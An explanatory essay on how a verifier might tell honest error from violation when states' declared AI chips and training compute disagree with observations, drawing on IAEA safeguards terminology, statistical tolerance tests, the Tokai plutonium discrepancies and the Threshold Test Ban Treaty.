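# Resolving discrepancies between declared and observed AI compute: honest error or violation

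## What states would declare about AI compute, and why the figures would not match

In AI policy, "compute" means the computation used to build and run AI systems, and by extension the hardware that performs it. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states limit AI by treaty and check one another's compute. Each state would make a declaration, a formal statement of which AI chips it holds, where they are and what it uses them for. A verifier, either an international body or another state, would compare the declaration with what it can independently count, measure and photograph. Sometimes the two would disagree. Until someone explains the mismatch, it is only a discrepancy, and the difficulty is deciding when a discrepancy shows that the inspected state has broken the rules.

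No treaty of this kind is in force in December 2026, so any account of how one would work is a proposal or a worked hypothetical. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. They kept that concession in the conference version of July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states also lacked the technology to verify rules on data-centre computation, but could probably have it after about five years of serious effort.

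### Chips, operations and two kinds of work

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, which consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. From here on, "chip" means an accelerator. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on such a chip. The total amount of computing is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips differ widely in speed, so the proposals need a common unit. Scher and colleagues use the H100, a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, which peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity.

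Chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers at each step. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most chips that do inference can also train, as noted in the *Summary* of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI with present methods. A state can therefore own exactly the chips it declared and still use them for work it did not declare.

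Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit AI capabilities directly than count chips and operations, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute is the available substitute, and it suits inspection better than the other ingredients of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, while electricity and skilled people have many other uses. High-end chips are specialised and bulky, and they come through a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the most advanced lithography machines.

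Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Some newer models also gain abilities by computing for longer during inference, which involves no new training run to declare.

### Two proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI starts with the United States and China and would later include other countries. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need an advance report with the code, the data and an estimate of total compute, and then approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips in separate rooms or buildings still count as one set if fast links join them or if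 they work on a job together.

Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so someone below the limit could run a small experiment in private but would struggle to complete a banned one. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are best guesses and the limit might have to drop to 8. Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects ceilings on total training compute from four proposals, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

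The register is the important part of the draft for mismatches, because an inspector might find any of its entries to be wrong. Within 120 days, each state would list every chip in its covered clusters by location, type, quantity, and serial number where one exists, along with the connections between chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

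*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a looser bargain, meant as a "reference case" for analysis rather than a treaty text. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have warning of the other's large runs. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if the evidence suggested a breach. Daley assumes, without trying to show it, that both governments want such a deal.

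The MIRI draft makes an accurate register an obligation in itself, so 500 missing chips would be a problem however they were used. Under Daley's scheme, the same missing chips would matter mainly because they could indicate an undeclared training run.

### A fictional declaration

A made-up site gives the later arguments some numbers to work on. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is very close to an H100. It declares that over 90 days the chips ran at 30 per cent utilisation, meaning that they did 30 per cent of the operations they could have done at peak speed. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the declared total is

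100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors can count the chips, and the length of the reporting period is not in dispute. The peak speed comes from a manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format. Utilisation is harder to verify, and a small error in it can matter a great deal. If the true value were 31 per cent, the site would have done 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP more than it declared, enough for seven training runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling. One such run is about 0.4 per cent of the declared total, or about nine hours of the site's ordinary work.

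Honest people could also count the same work differently. Training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later because storing them would be slower. Baker and colleagues distinguish between the number of operations the model needs and the number the hardware performs, including repeats. If an operator reports the first number and a verifier estimates the second, they will disagree even though neither is at fault. In their draft, Scher and colleagues resolve a related ambiguity about number formats by using the higher of two counts. Without rules like that, a treaty would produce discrepancies from the start.

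### What a verifier can observe

Each method of observation tests a different part of the declaration.

| Observation | Declared figure it tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' count of chips on site | Number of chips at a location | Gives no information about what the chips compute |
| Serial numbers, checked against production and sales records | Type and identity of each chip; transfers between sites | Some chips may lack a usable number |
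| Electricity use | Hours of active use and, indirectly, utilisation | Equal power can go with unequal amounts of computing |
| Satellite images | Existence, place and rough size of a site | Unreliable for small sites |
| Network records of traffic between chips | Declared purpose, such as training or inference | Touches commercial and state secrets |
| Activity logs, with some of the jobs run again | The particular job and its FLOP | Needs hardware that both sides trust |

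Satellites can observe data centres without the inspected state's permission, but they can miss small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below it. This is mostly because of cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a large cooling plant that looks odd on so small a building. At 1,000 the equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 the installation fits in a 12-metre container. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the size at which satellites work well, so for small clusters a verifier would depend on sales records, domestic police work, inspections and informants. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller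 sites.

Electricity meters can show fairly directly how many hours the chips were active. Converting those hours into operations is much harder because the utilisation of AI chips varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, according to Baker and colleagues, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. In one method they describe, the verifier assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently, works out how many chip-hours those jobs should have taken, and asks about any extra hours. The verifier has to assume high efficiency, or a cheating operator could tune its software and use the time saved for secret work.

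The fictional site's chips were active for 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 30, an honest operator's declared work accounts for only 162 million of them. The unexplained quarter would be enough, at the assumed efficiency, for more than seventy runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling. Baker and colleagues foresee this problem and suggest assuming an efficiency that operators reach in practice, and helping those who fall short. That should shrink the gap, though I doubt it would close it. How large a gap a treaty should tolerate is a separate problem.

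Network records reveal more about the kind of work being done. Training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so traffic can help distinguish the two. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya proposes devices on the cables that record evidence of every job. The verifier would at first receive only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the records, and could later demand a secure check of a random sample of the originals. Cankaya wants this detail because a site could report its total FLOP correctly and still run an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Totals remain useful for rules about the size of training runs, but a matching total is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks.

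All these methods assume that the verifier knows where to look, but at first it would have incomplete information about the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which covers only sites that can be confirmed from public sources, accounts for 15 per cent of them.

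Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is loose, at ten times the number of chips in the fictional site. With that many chips unaccounted for, a state's first declaration could disagree with the verifier's estimate because the estimate was wrong.

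### A mismatch has no label

Cankaya calls the resulting difficulty the attribution problem. A failed check, such as a fingerprint that does not match its record, does not by itself show whether someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The same goes for a missing serial number or an unexplained block of chip-hours.

The verifier can err in two directions, one of which is to accept false excuses for cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. Suppose the instruments catch 90 per cent of cheating, but the verifier accepts a claim of malfunction in nine out of ten of those cases. The chance that a cheat suffers any consequence is then 9 per cent, and even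 perfect instruments would raise it only to 10 per cent. A patient cheat could also build up a serious violation from small incidents, each of them excusable.

Treating every fault as cheating fails faster. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed its check, the verifier would make false accusations daily, and the agreement would soon collapse. As a warning, Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken assessment, made before the 2003 war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

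Arms control negotiators faced this problem in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. On-site inspections were meant to settle doubtful cases. As Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

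Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system before anyone relies on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and where they come from. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a verdict of technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps, and asks readers what could carry over from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors have long had separate names for a mismatch, a suspicious mismatch and a violation.

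## Discrepancy, anomaly, noncompliance: the grades used in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors to nuclear sites since 1962. Its safeguards are checks to verify that states keep their promises about nuclear material, chiefly that none of it goes into weapons. Operators and governments keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the terms for a mismatch. The definitions show how inspectors classify a problem before anyone calls it a violation, but they have no legal status, and the IAEA does not intend them to settle disputes over what an agreement means.

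### From an open question to a violation

The widest term is "safeguards implementation issue", which covers anything the IAEA comes across that needs clarification or follow-up. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within an operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of these and evidence from inspectors, cameras and seals. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, meaning the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, or from misuse of other items under safeguards. The term also covers anything else that keeps the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the state. Noncompliance is a state's violation of its safeguards agreement.

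A case need not pass through all four grades. A refused visit, for example, can be an anomaly without first being a discrepancy, since there are no two figures to compare. Noncompliance differs from the other three because it is a legal judgment, made by the IAEA's Board of Governors rather than the inspectors.

Most cases stay at the lower grades. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for a programme that assists the IAEA, anomalies and discrepancies "normally result from innocent causes". Inspectors therefore look for the cause. If they find neither an innocent cause nor another satisfactory explanation, the IAEA may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing, without having to prove where it went. The size of a discrepancy also affects its grade. When the IAEA evaluates a site's accounts for a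 period and finds a significant difference in the inventory, it classifies the discrepancy as a possible anomaly.

A matter can also become serious because it hinders verification. The IAEA gives eight examples of possible anomalies, and only one is directly about a missing quantity. The others include refusing or restricting access that the IAEA has a right to, changing a facility's design without reporting it, departing significantly from the agreed system of records and reports, and tampering with the IAEA's equipment. The last example is an inability to meet a safeguards objective in a state, "regardless of the reason".

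That breadth follows from the logic of inspection. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes the assumption that a violation will leave signs, physical or in the records, that inspectors should be able to detect, so if they find none, they may conclude that the state complies. This inference is weaker when inspectors are less likely to see the signs, as when a state closes a building to inspectors or stops keeping usable records, whether or not anything is missing.

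The IAEA may be unable to draw a safeguards conclusion about a state even when no one has committed misconduct. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA drew conclusions that year for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old version of a simplified protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, blamed limitations in the protocol's text for the missing conclusions.

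The 2001 edition of the IAEA's Glossary listed obstructing inspectors, interfering with equipment and violating the agreed reporting system as examples of noncompliance. The 2022 edition gives no examples in its definition of noncompliance and lists similar conduct among possible anomalies. This leaves room for inquiry before an accusation of noncompliance, although refusing agreed access can still violate the agreement.

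Bytchkov and Carlson think noncompliance can involve either a major violation, such as diversion, or a case where the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion and there are sufficient grounds to report the state. The Board may also decide that a matter is less serious and treat it as an anomaly to resolve with the state. Anomalies alone may not prove a weapons programme. In the cases they cite, the proof came from the state's own admission (Libya and Romania) or from documents and other evidence of weapons work (Iraq).

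### Items and bulk material

How inspectors interpret a difference depends on whether they can count the material. At an item facility, such as most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays in separate, intact units, which inspectors count, identify and check for alterations. At a bulk facility, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the material is a powder, liquid or gas, so measuring it requires weighing, sampling and analysis.

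For both, the accounts cover a defined area over the period between two physical inventories. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A positive MUF means less material is present than the books show, while a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

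For items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of a problem, perhaps an accounting mistake, that needs investigating. For bulk material, it expects a nonzero MUF because no measurement is exact and processing is messy. It uses statistical tests only for bulk material, to judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF. The uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its accounts ranges from 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant to 25 per cent at a separate waste store, with 1 per cent expected at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

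AI chips are items. Suppose the fictional data centre from the previous section begins a period with 100,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 1,500. Its book inventory is 100,500. If inspectors then count 100,460, MUF is 40 chips. Because chips are counted in whole units, the operator cannot attribute the missing 40 to measurement uncertainty. The cause may be mundane, such as a pallet counted twice on arrival, but someone has to find it.

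A count that shows no discrepancy can also be misleading. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Borrowed servers or empty casings would conceal missing chips in a data centre in the same way. A verifier would need to check serial numbers and test some of the chips. It might also need to visit two sites on the same day, as the IAEA does to counter borrowing.

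FLOP are more like bulk material, because a verifier can only estimate them. If the operator declares 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the verifier estimates 2.2 × 10^26, the difference might well be honest measurement error.

The equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) does not carry over directly to computing. Inspectors can measure uranium again because it remains in the tank, but the operations a chip has performed leave no stock to inventory. A closer counterpart is the IAEA's operator–inspector difference, the gap between the value an operator declares for an item and the value an inspector measures. For computing, the inspector's value would depend heavily on records made while the chips were running.

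Some of those records would be easy to abuse. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that an operator could adjust to reach a convenient MUF figure if nobody verifies them, such as waste discarded or material lost in nuclear reactions. Crashed jobs, hardware tests and idle hours could be used the same way in an AI declaration. An operator might hide a secret training run by recording its chip-hours as failed runs, and the declared and observed totals would still agree.

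The IAEA treats transcription mistakes separately from measurement error, so an allowance for imprecise instruments does not excuse a mistyped figure. The operator has to file a correction that identifies the earlier entry. An AI register should require the same, because if operators could overwrite old figures, inspectors would lose the history they need to tell a typing error from a deliberate change to what was declared.

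If chips are treated as items and FLOP as bulk, the strict rule applies to what is easy to count, which is not always what is most dangerous. Forty missing chips would require an investigation, but at 30 per cent utilisation they would need about two years and eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A whole training run of that size might pass as ordinary error in the site's declared FLOP.

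### What the state hears, and how often

A state under safeguards can learn from the IAEA's routine statements, before any accusation, that its figures disagree with the agency's. Two of these statements are named after paragraph 90 of the model text used for agreements with most states without nuclear weapons.

| Statement | Usual timing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 90(a), on inspection results | Within 60 days after each inspection | Work done, discrepancies found, and whether they are resolved |
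| 90(b), on conclusions | Within 60 days after the end of the month in which the IAEA verified the inventory | Technical conclusions for one accounting area and period, including MUF |
| Import communication | Every three months | International shipments and receipts with no match |
| Transit matching statement | Every six months | Domestic and international transfers with no match |
| Timeliness statement | Every six months | Delays in the state's accounting reports |

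The 90(a) statement is preliminary because the IAEA may still be evaluating what its inspectors collected. Transit matching compares the sender's and receiver's reports of the same shipment. If one site reports sending a drum of uranium and no other site reports receiving it, the shipment stays on the list until the matching report is found. The same routine could catch many clerical errors with little effort in an AI agreement, since each chip that leaves one register ought to appear in another.

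The IAEA leaves very small amounts off its lists of unmatched transfers. The cut-off is about 0.002 of a significant quantity, and a significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium that is 8 kilograms, so the cut-off is about 16 grams. The cut-off only determines what is listed and does not permit a state to lose 16 grams.

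There is no agreed significant quantity of AI chips, and the cut-off depends heavily on which quantity is chosen. One candidate is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run in 90 days. With the fictional site's chips and utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 430 chips. The cut-off would be 0.002 of that, which is less than one chip, so every unmatched chip would go on the list. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the highest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, the cut-off would be about 860 chips.

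A cut-off that large would encourage a state to move chips in small lots. Nuclear rules on advance notice of exports address this by adding together successive small shipments to the same country over three months. An AI agreement with a large cut-off would need a similar rule.

### Three incidents at the fictional site

Suppose the site sends 400 chips to another declared data centre on 3 March. The IAEA's deadline for reporting inventory changes is 30 days after the end of the month, so under that rule the record would be due by 30 April. When inspectors visit in early May, the record has not arrived and they count 99,600 chips against a book figure of 100,000, which is a discrepancy. If they find all 400 serial numbers at the other site, they have an innocent cause and can mark the discrepancy as resolved, though the delay still goes into the next timeliness statement. If records were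 habitually late across the state's sites, the verifier could reasonably call this a significant departure from the reporting system, and so a possible anomaly.

The IAEA's definition of noncompliance, read literally, would cover even one late record, because reporting on time is an obligation. Bytchkov and Carlson's narrower reading fits this case better, because a single late form that hid nothing is not a major violation and did not stop inspectors from finding the chips.

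Suppose inspectors find a broken seal on a hall of 5,000 chips that the state had declared switched off. The broken seal shows that someone may have gained access, but it doesn't show that any chips were removed. The IAEA expects prompt notice when a seal breaks, and it recognises that people break seals by accident or in an emergency. If the operator reported a coolant leak that day and the repair records match, this is an implementation issue with a likely explanation. An unreported break with signs of tampering would be a possible anomaly, even if every chip were still in its rack.

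In nuclear safeguards, inspectors ultimately settle a doubt about a seal by verifying the material itself. Counting the 5,000 chips would show that none were missing, but not whether they had been running. At 30 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in just under eight days. The verifier would therefore also need to know how long the seal had been open, which some electronic seals record, and whether the hall had drawn power.

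In the last incident, the operator refuses to let inspectors into a building that the agreement gives them the right to enter. This is immediately a possible anomaly, even without a missing chip or conflicting record. If the agreement gave them no such right, the refusal alone would not fit the IAEA's example.

The state might have a respectable reason for refusing access, such as protecting a customer's model. Nuclear safeguards allow for this through managed access, in which the state and the IAEA arrange a visit that protects commercial or other sensitive information but must still let inspectors do their work. A data centre could cover its screens and let inspectors read serial numbers and power meters. If that answered their question, the matter could be closed. If the state kept the building closed and offered no substitute, the verifier might never be able to show that any chip had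 been misused. A case for noncompliance would then have to rest on the refusal and on what the verifier could not rule out because of it.

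## How large a difference must be before it counts

Two honest estimates of the same quarter's computing will almost never agree exactly. A verifier that queried every mismatch in FLOP would be querying every site all the time, so it needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts as measurement error. The IAEA tests whether discrepancies in bulk nuclear material are statistically significant, and the same arithmetic works for FLOP.

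### The test on one quarter's figures

The fictional data centre declared 2.33 × 10^26 FLOP for its 90 days. Suppose the operator's figure is uncertain by 3 per cent, and the verifier estimates 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the electricity meters, with an uncertainty of 10 per cent. Both percentages are invented, and 10 per cent is optimistic because the utilisation of AI chips varies widely.

Each percentage is a standard deviation, written σ and called sigma, which describes the typical size of an error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about 68 per cent of measurements land within one sigma of the true value and about 95 per cent within two. In FLOP, the operator's sigma is 0.07 × 10^26 and the verifier's is 0.26 × 10^26. The gap between their figures has a sigma of its own. Independent errors sometimes cancel, so they combine as squares:

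σ of the gap = √(0.07² + 0.26²) × 10^26 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The gap is also 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or one sigma. Honest figures would differ by at least that much in about a third of quarters, so the verifier has little reason to ask questions. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the verifier's figure, so sigma would fall only to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP even if the operator kept perfect records.

The verifier assumes the declaration is true unless the gap is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. The IAEA typically sets the limit at two or three sigma. Honest results fall within two sigma in 95.45 per cent of cases and within three sigma in 99.73 per cent. At the fictional site, these limits are 5.4 × 10^25 and 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

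An honest site that crosses the limit by chance causes a false alarm. Suppose the verifier checks 100 such sites every quarter, or 400 tests a year. Even if every declaration is true, a two-sigma limit will produce about 18 false alarms a year, nine of them at sites that seem to have computed more than they declared. A three-sigma limit will produce about one. The IAEA fixes its false alarm rate before it tests, generally at a small value such as 1 per cent, to limit the number of cases inspectors must investigate. At that rate, 400 tests would produce about four false alarms a year.

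With a stricter standard of proof, the verifier misses more violations. Suppose the operator leaves 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of its declaration, enough for fifty training runs at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The average gap would then be slightly below the two-sigma limit, and the test's power, its probability of catching a real violation, would be 44 per cent. The table gives the chance that the verifier's estimate exceeds the declaration by more than the limit, with sigma held at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

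| Hidden computing in one quarter | Alarm with a two-sigma limit | Alarm with a three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 0.4% |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 44% | 13% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96% | 76% |

The operator would face a 90 per cent chance of detection at two sigma only if it hid about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of what it declared.

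Most alarms would still be false. If 4 of the 400 tests covered a quarter with 5 × 10^25 hidden FLOP, the two-sigma limit would catch about two of them and would also flag about nine honest sites for apparent excess. An alarm therefore justifies questioning the state but is weak grounds for accusing it. A gap inside the limit is not necessarily harmless either, because financial auditors recognise that a small error can matter for what it conceals.

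The test also needs a value for sigma. The IAEA derives it from past inspections, by comparing what operators declared with what inspectors measured for the same items. An AI verifier would have no such history in its first years, so it would have to start with a guess or run trials. Daley proposes that agencies, laboratories and chip makers jointly test verification systems before governments settle their treaty positions, and report the results with confidence intervals.

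A tolerance based on sigma gets wider as measurement gets worse. The IAEA guards against this by comparing each plant's sigma with an international standard for that type of plant. Without a similar standard for data centres, an operator could widen its own tolerance by keeping vague records.

### Four quarters, and two kinds of error

If the fictional site shows the same one-sigma gap in each of four quarters, the yearly gap is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. How the verifier should interpret that gap depends on where the errors come from.

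Random error makes some measurements too high and others too low. If the errors in the four quarters are independent, they partly cancel, and the sigma of the yearly gap is only twice the quarterly sigma (the square root of four), or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The yearly gap is then two sigma, right at the limit, so it is worth asking about even though none of the quarterly gaps was on its own.

Systematic error, or bias, stays the same each time. If the verifier assumes that the site's cooling plant takes 20 per cent of the electricity when it really takes 28, its estimate will be too high by roughly the same amount every quarter. With such an error, the yearly sigma is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the quarterly one. The yearly gap is therefore still one sigma, and another year of the same readings would not make it more significant.

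How well the test catches cheating also depends on whether errors are independent from quarter to quarter or shared. If the site hides 5 × 10^25 FLOP every quarter, a two-sigma test on the year's total has a 96 per cent chance of detecting it when the errors are independent. When they are entirely shared, the chance stays at 44 per cent, the same as for a single quarter.

Real instruments have both kinds of error. If the verifier's 10 per cent consisted of 6 per cent random error and 8 per cent bias, which again combine as squares, a year of quarterly readings would reduce the total to about 8.5 per cent. More readings could never reduce it below 8 per cent. The verifier can remove the bias only by finding its cause, usually by measuring something whose true value is already known.

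### Missing plutonium at Tokai

A long-running bias is the most likely explanation for much of the plutonium that Japan could not account for at Tokai, where a reprocessing plant has separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel since 1977. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms, 206 kilograms less than expected. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 nuclear bombs, though an official mainly blamed poor measurement and miscalculation. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the expected total. Averaged over 25 years, it was roughly 8 kilograms a year, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

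By April the science ministry had explained most of it. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), 106 kilograms had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 had decayed during storage and another 12 had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. The ministry also pointed out that the expected total was an estimate, because it is hard to calculate how much plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel. It reported that the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

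Whether 59 kilograms is a large difference depends on the kind of error. Suppose the uncertainty was 1 per cent, as the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant, and output was equal in each of the 25 years. If each year's error was independent, sigma for the whole period would be about 14 kilograms, and 59 would be more than four sigma, far too much to attribute to chance. If the same error recurred every year, sigma would be about 71 kilograms and 59 would be unremarkable. This comparison is rough because the IAEA's 1 per cent applies to a plant's measured accounts, not to a calculation of what reactors produced. It still shows that the same difference can look damning or trivial depending on an assumption that nobody can check from the accounts.

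Sampling at Tokai gave direct evidence of a recurring error. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste tanks at random. The results, which reached the Japanese authorities in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, the IAEA, Japan and the operator improved the operator's methods for preparing and analysing samples. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium because it had measured the waste itself. Those measurements are better evidence than a statistical argument that the loss could have been an accident, but the public explanation came seven years after the agreement to take samples.

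An earlier case at Tokai ended more simply. In 1994 Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kilograms of plutonium missing from the accounts, almost nine significant quantities, had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck," a spokesman for the operator said, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. The operator could locate the plutonium because it was still physically there, which would not be true of past computing.

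Sometimes an authority responds to a discrepancy by saying it is within tolerance. When the British plant at Sellafield could not account for nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium, the UK Atomic Energy Authority called the amount "within international standards" and said it had no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. The IAEA could make a stronger claim about Tokai, where inspectors had sampled the waste that held much of the missing material.

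### The 150-kiloton limit

In the plutonium cases, the inspected state mostly accepted that there was a gap and helped to explain it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows what can happen when rivals disagree about the measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, although they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

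The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty knew that even the people who build a bomb cannot predict its yield exactly. They therefore reached an understanding, later nicknamed the "whoops" clause, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, a 1976 memorandum from Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, set out the terms. A breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States would review each breach to check whether it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The American ambassador was not to commit to any figure for how large a "slight" breach could be.

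Leaving out the figure made the allowance vague and hard to enforce. In the memorandum *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Iklé (1976), the head of the US arms control agency, called the understanding "too loose" and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. But stating an allowance of, say, 10 kilotons might have turned the 150-kiloton limit into a 160-kiloton one, and the United States already planned to test at design yields right up to 150.

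The understanding covered only overshoots by the tester, leaving the observer's errors to the tolerance. An AI treaty would also need to treat the two separately. A training run might exceed its approved total because hardware failed and the operator had to repeat some of the work. The excess would appear in the operator's own logs, and the parties would have a real breach to discuss even if the verifier's measurements were perfect.

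#### How the estimates went wrong

American seismologists estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from the size of the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They had derived their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock under the test site weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a Soviet test looked bigger than a Nevada test of the same yield. The effect can be large. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of a 1965 American explosion in Alaska that had an announced yield of 80 kilotons but measured 300 by the Nevada formula.

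The formula therefore needed a correction for the difference in rock. In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted this, but chose a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this reduced the risk of missing a violation but raised the risk of a false alarm. Such caution belongs in the limit, where everyone can see and debate it. Because the panel built it into the measurement instead, officials who later read the yield estimates had no obvious way to know they were biased upward.

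From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. A 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if every test had stayed at or below 150 kilotons. If a country tests exactly at a limit, measurement error will put about half of the estimates above it. Evernden and Marsh also concluded, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), that poor allowance for geology had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

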